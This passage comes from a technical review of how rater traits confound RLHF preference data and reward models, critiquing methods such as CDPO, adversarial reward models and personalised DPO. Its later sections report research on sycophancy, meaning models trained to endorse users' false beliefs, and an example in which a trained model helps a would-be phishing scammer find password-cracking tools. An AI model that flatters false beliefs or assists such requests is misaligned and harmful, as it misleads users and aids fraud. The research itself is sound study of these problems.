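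Finally, a difference between two raters doesn't show that a recorded trait caused it. Of the 40 cases, 26 had only two raters, and many concerned greetings, which is far too little data to estimate, for example, how religious and non-religious people differ. Raters also chose to type these messages, and religious people who ask a chatbot whether God exists may differ from those who would never ask.

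#### Disagreement and inconsistency

People can disagree because they want different things or because neither has a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings reflect unstable preferences. They looked at cases where the same PRISM participant rated responses to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

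That 20 percent is not a rate of inconsistency, because 71 of the 136 pairs had different responses, which raters are supposed to score differently. The other 65 had identical responses, and in 44 of these the same model had written both. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If four in five of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce the reported average of 23.7, but the 44 pairs with identical responses from the same model differed by only 35.

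Those 35 points are not directly comparable with the 35.4 points between different people, because the 44 cases were selected for scores that differed by at least 15 points, whereas the comparison between people includes those who agreed. The similar figures therefore don't show that participants disagreed with themselves as much as with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they classified only inconsistent cases, they cannot estimate how often consistent ratings lack a stable preference behind them. The 44 duplicates that Kirk and colleagues found were not selected for disagreement, which helps explain their much smaller average difference.

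Some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as ratings on different occasions may come from a single screen. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model, and these can be identical. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and scored two copies of a reply that referred to investing money, giving one 100 and the other 50. The participant is unlikely to have had two conversations in which both the message and this reply matched word for word. In four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, one score is exactly 50, so some participants may have left a slider at its midpoint.

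Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved text about which nobody would have a stable preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases involved responses that a person could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment. Still, greetings are also common among the texts that different people happened to share, so some of the disagreement between people may also reflect the lack of a real preference.

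A better way to separate a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters is to have some raters judge the same pair twice, some time apart, and have other people judge it too. SciArena, the website for questions about scientific literature, did this with choices rather than scores. Researchers matched their own earlier votes 94 percent of the time, and a second expert matched them 82 percent of the time. If the second expert had been as likely as the original researcher to choose each response, the two figures should have been about the same, unless researchers remembered their first vote. Most of the 12-point gap is therefore probably disagreement between people.

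An auditor should repeat this check for each kind of rater, because inconsistency can look like a difference in preference. Suppose experts and novices both prefer a detailed response 80 percent of the time, but novices click at random on half their comparisons. Novices will choose the detailed response 65 percent of the time, and the data will show a 15-point difference in preference that doesn't exist.

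Removing inconsistent raters can itself change the labels. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so weighting the remaining raters by those traits would not undo the change.

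Part of this association may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency would therefore keep harsh raters more often, even if they were no more careful than others.

### From labels to the reward model

A reward model receives texts and labels but no description of the rater. It can still learn from rater traits if the prompts contain evidence of them, or if it memorises particular people's choices. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset with data from about 770 people in India and the United States who mostly wrote their own prompts.

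They measured counterfactual memorization, which compares a reward model's performance on the same comparison with and without that comparison in its training data:

memorization = average P(correct choice | trained on it) − average P(correct choice | not trained on it)

For instance, a model might give the recorded choice a probability of 0.95 if it was trained on that choice and 0.55 if it was not. The difference, 0.40, is the part of its performance that does not come from general rules learned from other comparisons.

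To estimate these averages, the researchers trained a small reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each person's comparisons were all included in 20 subsets and all left out of the other five. Splitting by person is essential because, if some of a pharmacist's comparisons had stayed in training, the model could have learned her tastes and used them to predict her other choices.

The researchers then trained a second model to predict each comparison's memorization from features of the responses and the rater's recorded traits. In PRISM, the traits contributed 0.06 to the prediction on average, compared with 0.45 for the identities of the models that wrote the responses. In Community Alignment, the traits contributed 0.19, second only to a measure of how strongly people favoured the chosen response. Most of that contribution came from participants who had at most completed secondary school.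 The reward model did much worse on their comparisons when it had not trained on them.

Two features of the analysis may exaggerate the role of traits. First, the same person's comparisons could appear in both the training and test data for the second model. Among 770 people, a combination of age, education, ethnicity and politics may identify an individual, so an apparent effect of traits could partly be an effect of particular people. An auditor should split this analysis by person as well. Second, the researchers trained each reward model for three passes through the data to make memorization visible, although one pass gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. A normally trained model would probably memorize less.

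#### Education or recruitment wave

Verhoeven and colleagues noticed that nearly all the less-educated participants had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to add more of them. The table gives each group's rounded share of all participants.

| | At most secondary education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 85% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% |

This resembles strict routing, with two nearly empty cells. A regression that included both education and recruitment wave would give a separate estimate for each, but those estimates would depend largely on about 15 less-educated people in the first wave and about eight more-educated people in the second.

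The researchers favour the recruitment wave as the explanation, because they found no difference between the less-educated group and other participants in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. PRISM gives this explanation some support, since Kirk and colleagues collected that dataset within one month and participants whose education ended with secondary school showed almost no additional memorization. But the two datasets come from different people doing different tasks, so education could matter in one and not in the other.

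The recruitment wave is not a full explanation either, since joining later cannot by itself change which response someone prefers. The wave may reflect differences in recruitment channel, pay or instructions, but Verhoeven and colleagues had little information about how raters were recruited. A developer would need more labels from less-educated people if they want different answers, but would need to collect the second wave's labels again if that wave had different instructions.

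Another possibility is that labels from the second wave were less consistent. Each training subset left out about a fifth of all participants, so it would typically have included about 80 of the roughly 100 people in the second wave. If the group had shared a distinctive taste, and its members could be identified from their prompts, the reward model should have learned that taste from the 80 and applied it to the rest. The model's poor performance suggests that the prompts don't identify the group, or that its members' labels had little in common.

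If the prompts don't identify the group, the trait has little effect on X in the causal graph, and the problem is disagreement rather than confounding. If the labels have little in common, the cause might be varied tastes or careless choices. An auditor could train a reward model only on data from some members of the second wave and test it on the other members. If it predicted their choices better than a model trained on the same amount of first-wave data, the group would have shared preferences that the full model had missed.

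#### When similar people are left out together

The 25 training subsets can introduce confounding of their own. Suppose two people have the same unusual taste and are missing from the same five subsets. The reward model will do badly on the first person's comparisons in those runs, partly because it wasn't trained on the second person's comparisons either. The calculation will count the whole drop as memorization of the first person's comparisons.

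Verhoeven and colleagues reduced this problem by searching for an assignment that rarely left the same people out together. In their assignment, any two people were left out together at most three times out of five, whereas random assignment often led to four or five. They did not balance it by recruitment wave or level of education, so some runs may have left out more of the second wave than others.

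An auditor would have to leave a whole group out of training to measure what the model learns from it. The researchers similarly recommend evaluating on test sets that include groups of people absent from training. Such a test would show how well the reward model serves people unlike its raters, but a failure could still be due to unfamiliar prompts, different tastes or noisy labels.

Memorization is also only indirect evidence of confounding. A confounded reward model may predict new raters well, as long as they write the same kinds of prompt as the old ones. A more direct test compares the model's predictions with cross-ratings from a random sample of the pool. In the worked example, cross-raters would favour the detailed response equally often on both kinds of prompt, while a model that had learned the authors' choices would predict a difference of 24 percentage points between them.

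### What an auditor can do without rater identifiers

None of these audits is possible with the published HH-RLHF comparisons. Each row contains only a chosen and a rejected text, so an auditor can't tell whether two prompts came from the same person or keep one person's labels out of the training set. A random split will put comparisons by the same prolific raters in both the training and test sets, so test accuracy may overstate how well the reward model predicts other people's preferences.

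Anthropic's separate release of 38,961 harm-task conversations is more useful for studying prompts. According to the documentation by Ganguli and colleagues, each record includes the author's ID number and platform, a short description of the author's plan, the type and size of the model, and the author's rating of the attack's success. An auditor can test whether particular people keep returning to the same subjects, or whether workers from MTurk and Upwork attempt different attacks. Reviewers labelled the subjects of only 1,000 conversations, so the auditor would have to classify the rest. Anthropic notes that the labelled conversations cover two of the four types of model.

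The author's success rating can't replace the missing choices between responses, because it describes the whole conversation and comes from the person who tried to make the attack succeed. The listed fields don't include the reviewers' success ratings either, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison between authors and reviewers.

Some of the missing links may be recoverable. Anthropic trained its harmlessness model on comparisons from these attacks, and each conversation continued with the response its author found more harmful, so the rejected text in a comparison might match the beginning of a numbered conversation. An auditor would need to check matches carefully, since many people may open with the same words, and would still know only the author's number and platform. The method would not work for the helpful task, which has no equivalent release.

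The table shows what each kind of record makes possible. It assumes that raters wrote their own prompts and judged each pair once unless the collection protocol included repeats.

| Question | Texts and labels only | With a rater number | With rater traits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people write different kinds of prompt? | Cannot tell | Yes, person by person | Yes, and which traits predict it |
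| Do people choose differently on the same pair? | Only if the pair appears more than once | Yes, where pairs coincide | Yes, and whether groups differ |
| Are people consistent? | Cannot tell | Yes, if they judged repeats | Yes, and whether groups differ |
| Does the reward model work for new people? | Cannot tell | Yes, by splitting the data by person | Yes, and for which groups |

Auditors also need rater identifiers to estimate their uncertainty. Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information about raters in general than the same number of labels from different people. If each rater gives m labels with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of labels is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if 100 raters each give 100 labels with a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 920 independent ones. The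 loss could be greater in HH-RLHF, where a few people did much of the work, but nobody can calculate it from the published comparisons.

Identifying each rater by an arbitrary number still carries some privacy risk, because the number links everything that person wrote, and a long series of conversations may reveal who they are. The risk is higher in PRISM, which adds survey answers and deliberately covers sensitive subjects. Kirk and colleagues checked the data for personal information, replaced participants' identities with pseudonyms, and prohibited users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone. A company that considers release too risky even with these safeguards could keep the identifiers private and run the audits itself, but outsiders would have to trust its results.

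## Correcting for rater differences in training

A developer who finds that raters' traits affect both prompts and labels may not be able to afford a new dataset. Several training methods are designed to correct the existing labels. How well these methods work depends largely on overlap, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy reward models lose as overlap disappears.

### A controlled test on HH-RLHF

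Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave HH-RLHF's prompts synthetic labels for the opposite objective to simulate the comparisons the dataset lacks. For example, a question about hacking could also have a label for which answer was more helpful. They could then build training sets in which they chose the share of prompts, ρ, that matched the rater's objective.

Each training set had 30,000 comparisons. At ρ = 0.5, half of them were mismatched, so the kind of prompt gave no information about the objective. At ρ = 0.9, 3,000 were mismatched, and at ρ = 1.0 none were, as in the real dataset. Every reward model started from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) produced by Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model. The researchers kept Llama-3-8B frozen and trained the layers on top of it. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

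They compared three designs. The base model has one scoring network for both objectives. The two-head model has a shared network that extracts features from the text, followed by a separate output, or head, for each objective. The adversarial model adds a classifier that tries to guess the objective from the shared features, while the feature network learns to make guessing difficult. If U is the rater's objective, f the shared features, r_U the head for that objective and q the probability that the classifier gives to the true objective, the loss for one comparison is:

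loss = −log σ(r_U(f(X, Y_won)) − r_U(f(X, Y_lost))) + λ log q(U | f)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Training adjusts the classifier to raise q and the feature network to lower it, and λ sets the weight of this adversarial term. The hope is that if the features look alike for both objectives, a head trained mostly on one kind of prompt will still work on the other.

| Model | Mismatched, ρ = 0.5 | Mismatched, ρ = 0.9 | Mismatched, ρ = 1.0 | Matched, ρ = 1.0 |
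|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Two-head | 62.9% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial | 63.7% | 58.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversarial design is most useful when the data has some mismatched comparisons, but few. The first 3,000 raised its accuracy on mismatched prompts by 5.4 points, more than half of the 10.2 points it gained from 15,000. The base model gained 1.0 point from the first 3,000 and 5.1 points from 15,000.

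Without any mismatched comparisons, all three designs were within five points of guessing, and the adversarial one had no advantage. No architecture can fix this, because the training data then contain no evidence about which answer to a hacking question is more helpful. The helpfulness head could give those answers any scores without changing how well the model fits the data. Adding an adversary doesn't provide that evidence either, because when the kind of prompt completely determines the objective, features that hide the objective must also hide the kind of prompt.

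In the last two columns, the adversarial model does best and the base model worst on matched prompts. The order is reversed on mismatched prompts, although the gaps are small. A developer with the real HH-RLHF data could test only on matched prompts, so the results could mislead them when choosing between models.

The experiment is an easy case in some respects. The objective was recorded and had only two values, whereas expertise comes in many kinds and degrees, and datasets may not record it. The opposite-objective labels were also synthetic, and people asked to judge how helpful hacking advice is might choose less predictably.

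Adversarial training can also erase features that matter. If the recorded variable is medical expertise, the adversary can use drug names and exact doses in a prompt to identify clinicians, so training tends to remove that information from the features. But a good answer depends on the drug and the dose, whoever asked. Reducing λ preserves more of this information but also leaves more information about the rater, and the right balance is hard to find without mismatched labels to test on.

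### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

Le and colleagues try to correct confounding within DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference labels. DPO has no separate reward model. It calculates a score from the language model's own probabilities:

r(X, Y) = k log(π(Y | X) / π_ref(Y | X))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and k is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the labels.

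The method of Le and colleagues, Causal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), starts from the adjustment formula of causal inference. With U now standing for any recorded confounder, the formula is:

P(L = 1 | do(X, Y1, Y2)) = Σ P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, U) × P(U)

The "do" means somebody sets the texts by intervention, so U no longer influences which texts a rater sees. The sum has the same form as the population target, with the task instruction (for HH-RLHF) or the subreddit (for the Reddit dataset SHP) in place of the rater's traits.

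#### What the loss does

For each comparison, the algorithm inserts a value of U into the prompt as text and computes the penalty for the recorded label. It repeats this for other values of U and averages the penalties:

loss = average over U of −log σ(r(X, Y_won, U) − r(X, Y_lost, U))

It uses both instructions for HH-RLHF, and the main experiments on SHP sample four of the 18 subreddits. The algorithm ignores which value of U a comparison came from, so the model may train on a cooking forum's votes while the prompt names a forum for academics.

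This is a serious flaw. Suppose that 80 experts and 20 novices judge the same pair of responses, and that 64 of the experts and 8 of the novices choose the detailed one, the same proportions as for technical prompts in the earlier worked example. CDPO would train on all 100 labels twice, once with "expert" in the prompt and once with "novice". The detailed response would win 72 times in both cases.

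| How training uses the labels | Prediction for experts | Prediction for novices | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label with every value of U | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Each label with its own value of U | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The same result holds in general. Let q be the share of recorded comparisons that Y1 wins, and p the model's prediction when a given value of U is in the prompt. The average penalty for that value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. Because q is the same whichever value the algorithm inserts, a sufficiently flexible model will predict the unadjusted probability for every value of U. This is also the optimum of ordinary DPO.

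Le and colleagues' mistake is to fit the adjusted probability directly to the recorded labels. Those labels came from raters in the proportions P(U | X), so even a perfect fit gives 72 percent. The proof also replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. The paper prints the inequality for this step backwards, but this is harmless because the text correctly describes the new loss as an upper bound on the old one.

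A correct version would train on each label with its own value of U, predict the label under every value of U, and average the predicted probabilities, weighted by P(U). The developer could then train a final model on these averages instead of the original labels. For a pair with an average of 0.6, the penalty would be −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the final model's prediction without U.

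This would have worked in the example because both experts and novices judged the pair. In HH-RLHF, the first stage would have to predict helpfulness labels for hacking questions with no such labels in its training data, which is the ρ = 1.0 condition. In SHP, each post belongs to one subreddit, so any overlap has to come from similar posts in different communities.

#### What the results can show

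Le and colleagues trained three small language models and measured how often each gave the preferred response in a held-out comparison the higher score.

| Language model | SHP, DPO | SHP, CDPO | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 62.9% |

CDPO also scored higher than β-DPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts the constant k for each batch of data. The appendix on the experimental setup doesn't give the size of the test sets, but every accuracy in the paper matches a multiple of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests that each test used only 256 comparisons. If so, CDPO got 2, 5 and 7 more comparisons right than DPO on HH-RLHF, and 15, 8 and 15 more on SHP.

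The more often the two methods disagree, the more chance could contribute to the difference between their scores. If exactly one method was right on 50 of the 256 comparisons, the difference in their numbers of correct predictions would have a standard deviation of about 7. The HH-RLHF gains would then be within the range of chance, and the two largest SHP gains would be about two standard deviations. Testing three language models on the same comparisons would not give independent confirmation.

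Even a large and certain gain would not show that CDPO removes confounding. The held-out labels come from the same raters and protocol as the training labels, so a model scores best on them by predicting the unadjusted probability. On everyday prompts in the worked example, the detailed response wins 48 percent of recorded comparisons but would win 60 percent in the whole pool. A correctly adjusted model would favour the detailed response and match 48 percent of the held-out labels, while an unadjusted model would favour the plain response and match 52 percent. To test an interventional claim, researchers need labels from an intervention, such as cross-ratings or the mismatched prompts in the ρ experiment.

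If the SHP gains are real, they may come from something other than causal adjustment. CDPO processes each comparison several times with slightly different prompts, which could make training less sensitive to exact wording. Replacing the subreddit names with meaningless tags would test this explanation. The paper did vary the number of subreddits sampled, and accuracy was similar with two, four and six, with no consistent trend.

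Le and colleagues also asked AI judges to compare each trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, CDPO had the highest win rate in five of six cases, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the judge. For the largest model on SHP, CDPO won 55.5 percent of the time and DPO 55.0 percent with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, compared with 62.2 and 48.2 percent with Mistral-7B.

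Every judge had to say which response was more helpful, including on HH-RLHF's harm prompts. In one published example, a user planning phishing scams asks whether a password-cracking program is easy to use. The judge preferred CDPO's reply, which says that it is and that the user can find one online. This counted as a success for CDPO, although the method gives the harmlessness instruction half the weight.

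### Training a reward model that knows the rater

A developer can learn each rater's preferences first and decide how to combine them later, instead of averaging over raters during training. Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, propose a reward model, r(X, Y, rater), that scores a response for a particular person. The model can represent that person with an arbitrary ID number, a list of traits or their earlier writing.

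When the input identifies each rater only by an arbitrary number, the model learns an embedding for each rater and combines it with the text. Separate embeddings would mostly capture noise if each person gave only a few labels, so one version builds each embedding from a shared set of components in different proportions. Two raters who like short answers can then contribute to the same component. The model uses a generic embedding for people it has not seen. Training calculates two losses for each label, one with the rater's own embedding and one with the generic embedding, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines their relative weight.

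Li and colleagues tested the approach on comparisons of summaries, using the language model GPT-J 6B, and found that it matched individual preferences better than ordinary training did. This is evidence that the model can learn how raters disagree, but it provides little evidence about self-written prompts, because the raters had not written the texts being summarized.

Conditioning on the rater closes the path X ← A → L, since stable traits don't vary within one person. It requires a rater ID in every row and enough labels from each person to learn their tastes. Overlap is also harder to satisfy. A pharmacist who asks only about drugs provides no direct evidence about which travel advice she would prefer, so the model has to infer this from raters with similar embeddings, who may agree with her about drugs but not about travel.

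The generic embedding is trained on everyone's labels together, so it learns the preferences of whoever writes each kind of prompt rather than the population target. On technical prompts in the worked example, it would predict 72 percent, the figure for the raters who write those prompts, even if the individual embeddings were correct. A developer who wants the population figure should make a separate prediction for each rater in a representative sample and average the probabilities.

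#### Why the averaging needs separate predictions

Training the language model directly, without first predicting each group's choices, would take less computation. Shirali and colleagues studied whether this is possible when the goal is the average reward across kinds of rater. They prove that, even if every kind of rater judges every pair, a direct loss can reach the right answer with unlimited data only if it discards the comparisons on which the kinds disagree.

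Comparisons on which different kinds of rater agree can reveal the average of their score differences. Suppose an expert chooses the detailed response with probability 0.8 and a novice chooses it with probability 0.4, independently. Both choose it 32 percent of the time, and both reject it 12 percent of the time. The logarithm of 32/12 is 0.98, which is the sum of the two groups' score differences, so their average is 0.49. The method recovers the right number, but it discards the 56 percent of comparisons on which the raters disagree. With more kinds of rater, unanimous comparisons usually become rarer. Training a reward model for each kind of rater uses all the labels but requires more computation and storage.

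#### PRISM-X

For most personalised training methods, the published evidence comes from simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested one with real people. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset about two years after the original study and asked them to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training;
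- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- the same model after personalised DPO, using the method of Li and colleagues and each participant's own embedding;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions.

Each participant wrote an opening message in each of four subject areas, chose the best of the four responses, and then continued talking to all the models. The final ratings ran from 0 to 100.

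| Model | Chosen after the first response | Final rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came simply from training on PRISM. Learning the individual's preferences added about 1.5 rating points, a small but statistically significant gain. The difference in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), and participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised model first after the full conversation.

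Kirk and colleagues suggest that the prompts may already contain enough information about the people who wrote them. If people with different tastes ask different kinds of questions, ordinary training can learn which answers usually please the people who ask each kind. The confounding path then helps the pooled model, because the model needs to satisfy the same person who wrote the prompt. The result would be less reassuring for a developer who wants the population target.

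Participants may instead have agreed about most of what makes a response good, or the original data may have had too few ratings from each person to learn individual tastes. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per participant, spread over several subjects. Emotional wellbeing, one of the four subject areas, was absent from the original study, yet the trained models had about the same advantage there. This is some evidence against explaining the result by repeated topics alone, although a person's writing style could still reveal their tastes. Asking participants to judge responses to one another's prompts would separate these possibilities better. If the pooled model relies on clues about who wrote the prompt, the personalised model's lead over it should then widen.

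Response length complicates the comparison with the original model. The trained models' first responses were about 350 characters long, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model with a written description, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personalised model still had a significant advantage over the original after adjusting for length. But training caused the longer responses, so length is a mediator, and the adjusted figure omits part of training's effect. Length is also the main reason to be cautious about the poor result for written descriptions, because raters penalised those models largely for brevity. The researchers also used small models with unoptimised instructions.

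Both kinds of training also increased sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rewarded sycophantic responses even when the analysis held length constant.

### Weighting the labels

Weighting offers a way to reach the population target without a separate prediction for each rater. The developer multiplies the penalty for each label by:

weight = P(A) / P(A | X)

Each judgment's weight is the share of that kind of rater in the target population divided by their share among the people who judged that kind of prompt. In the worked example, the weight on technical prompts is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for experts and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for novices. The 64 experts and 8 novices who chose the detailed response then count as 40 + 20 = 60 out of a weighted total of 100, which is the correct 60 percent.

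Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective number of labels is roughly the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 64 for these 100 labels. If experts had judged 99 of the 100 comparisons, the single novice label would have a weight of 50, and the effective number would be about 4. Developers often cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the confounding. Weighting can't correct for rater differences on technical prompts if no novice judged one, because there are no novice labels to weight.

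When a company assigns prompts at random with chosen probabilities, it knows P(A | X) exactly. Sending 90 percent of medical prompts to doctors and 10 percent to general raters is enough, as long as raters don't skip tasks. With self-written prompts, an analyst has to estimate these probabilities, for instance by training a classifier to predict the rater's traits from the prompt. Errors matter most where the classifier is most confident, because an estimate of 1 percent produces twice the weight of an estimate of 2 percent.

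Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, use a related method on data in which each reader rates a single text. They multiply each rating by a ratio: the probability that the language model would write the text, divided by the probability that the study assigned that text to a reader. The average of these weighted ratings estimates how well readers would rate the model's writing, and training tries to increase it. The weights correct for the difference between how often the study assigned each text and how often the model would write it. The method needs no record of readers' traits, because random assignment already ensures that the readers of one text resemble the readers of another.

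A second version adds a model that predicts ratings:

value = average of weight × (rating − predicted rating) + average predicted rating of the model's own texts

If the predictions are ten points too high on the randomly assigned texts, the first term is negative and lowers the estimate to compensate. The estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are correct, a property called double robustness. Lin and colleagues can therefore train the prediction model on a large confounded dataset and use a smaller randomised one to correct it.

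This design is attractive for preference data, where a company may have millions of labels from prompt authors and a few thousand cross-ratings, but it would need adapting to paired comparisons. Lin and colleagues also assume that crowdsourced datasets are randomised experiments, which is untrue when raters write the prompts or can choose which tasks to skip.

Feedback from deployed products has another selection problem, because many users never give any. For example, people often copy a useful factual answer but seldom copy a reply they enjoyed in casual conversation. *CausalRM* (2026) weights each training example using the probability that a user would give feedback on that response. It also models errors in the feedback and reports large gains on safety benchmarks, including 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix. These weights correct for which responses receive feedback, but a developer may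 still need the weights for rater traits, since the users who give feedback on a given kind of prompt can differ from the target population.

### When nobody recorded the traits

Traits guessed from the prompts are a poor substitute for recorded ones. For example, a classifier might mark everyone who asks a technical question as an expert, and the developer might adjust for this guess as if it were a recorded trait. The guess depends only on the prompt, so it contains no information about the rater beyond what the reward model already has. It also removes the overlap that the adjustment needs, because novices who asked technical questions now count as experts.

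If the dataset has rater IDs, a rater's other choices provide better evidence. Kirk and colleagues mention Variational Preference Learning, a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and conditions the reward on it. This variable could serve as a proxy for expertise if people with similar training choose similarly across many comparisons. It could also reflect carelessness or a habit of choosing the first response, so an analyst should check what it predicts before treating it as a preference.

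Rater IDs also make it possible to use Shirali and colleagues' correction for the average reward, which pairs each label with another from the same person. When raters write their own prompts, however, the average is still over the people who wrote the prompts, so the correction doesn't remove the confounding path.

Even with completely anonymous labels, a developer can look for signs that a variable is missing. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a distribution of scores for each response, where an ordinary reward model predicts a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects the choice. The method can't distinguish confounding from ordinary disagreement, because it doesn't reveal whether the missing variable also affects the prompt. A narrow distribution doesn't rule out confounding either, because the labels will look unanimous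 if only experts ask a certain question and they all like the same answer.

Another option is to ask future raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses written reasons to direct a reward model towards the features that mattered to the person and away from unrelated context. If the pharmacist writes that she chose an answer because it explained the mechanism, the model is less likely to credit the answer's length. The paper studies the behaviour of agents, so its results may not carry over to language-model responses. An expert's reasons also can't show what a layperson would have chosen.

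Finally, a developer can calculate how much confounding would change a ranking. With two kinds of rater, the error is the difference between experts' share of the authors and their share of the population, multiplied by the difference between how often experts and novices prefer a response. Suppose that the two shares might differ by 30 points in either direction. If a response wins 72 percent of the recorded comparisons, experts' and novices' preference rates would have to differ by more than 73 points for the population to prefer the other response. If it wins 48 percent, a difference of 7 points would be enough to change the ranking. New labels are most worth buying for close results.

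## Choosing who judges which prompts

A developer who collects new labels can change the causal graph rather than only compensate for it by reweighting old labels. The developer first has to decide whether the people who write the prompts should also judge the responses.

### Should authors judge their own prompts?

Raters who write their own prompts know what they meant. If a pharmacist asks how to explain a drug interaction to a customer, she knows whether that customer is frightened or in a hurry, while any other rater has to guess. People can be bad at such guesses. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares how people labeled the emotions in their own posts with how outsiders labeled the same posts, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Agreement was low to fair, with kappas between 0 (no better than chance) and 0.45. Guessing which of two answers a stranger would find more useful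 is probably easier, since most prompts at least contain a request.

The check on SciArena, in which second experts agreed with prompt authors less often than the authors agreed with themselves, is closer to the problem. The second expert may have misread what the author needed, or may have understood it and preferred a different kind of answer. A company could tell these apart by asking authors to write a sentence about what they need before they see any responses, as Ganguli and colleagues had people describe their plan before each attack, and then showing that note to a random half of the cross-raters. If the raters who see the note agree with the author much more often than those who don't, the second group lacked context.

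Cross-raters also need to know whose preference to report. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to coding prompts and were told to choose the answer that better served a person described to them. A developer who wants the author target could use a similar instruction, but would collect guesses about authors' preferences. For the population target, cross-raters should report their own preferences.

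#### Belief-matching in preference data

The main argument against having raters judge responses to their own prompts is that their beliefs can affect both the prompt and the label. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They described the responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to predict which response the rater chose. The regression predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

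Because the user and the rater are the same person in HH-RLHF, this apparent preference for responses that agree with the user could equally be a preference for responses that agree with the rater.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the exercise on three datasets. An AI grader scored each response to a user's claim on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and leaves out ties.

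| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreement is often the right response, so the researchers also checked whether the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, preferred responses were more agreeable than the alternatives by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, only Chatbot Arena showed a strong preference for agreement, with a margin of 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

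Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection protocols explain part of the difference. They describe HH-RLHF's raters as being in a simulated user role and choosing as if they had written the requests, but under the protocol Bai and colleagues describe, the raters had written them. Chatbot Arena's voters also write their own prompts, as do Community Alignment's raters most of the time. Since raters in all three datasets mostly judged responses to their own prompts, comparing the datasets can't show how writing the prompt affects a rater's judgments.

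#### Agreeing with the user or with oneself

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts that convey a false belief. To measure bias, they take pairs in which one response endorses the belief and the other corrects it, convert the probability that raters prefer the endorsement into log-odds, and average over the pairs. If the average is positive, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will give endorsements the higher average score. They prove that mild optimisation against such a reward makes the language model endorse false beliefs more often.

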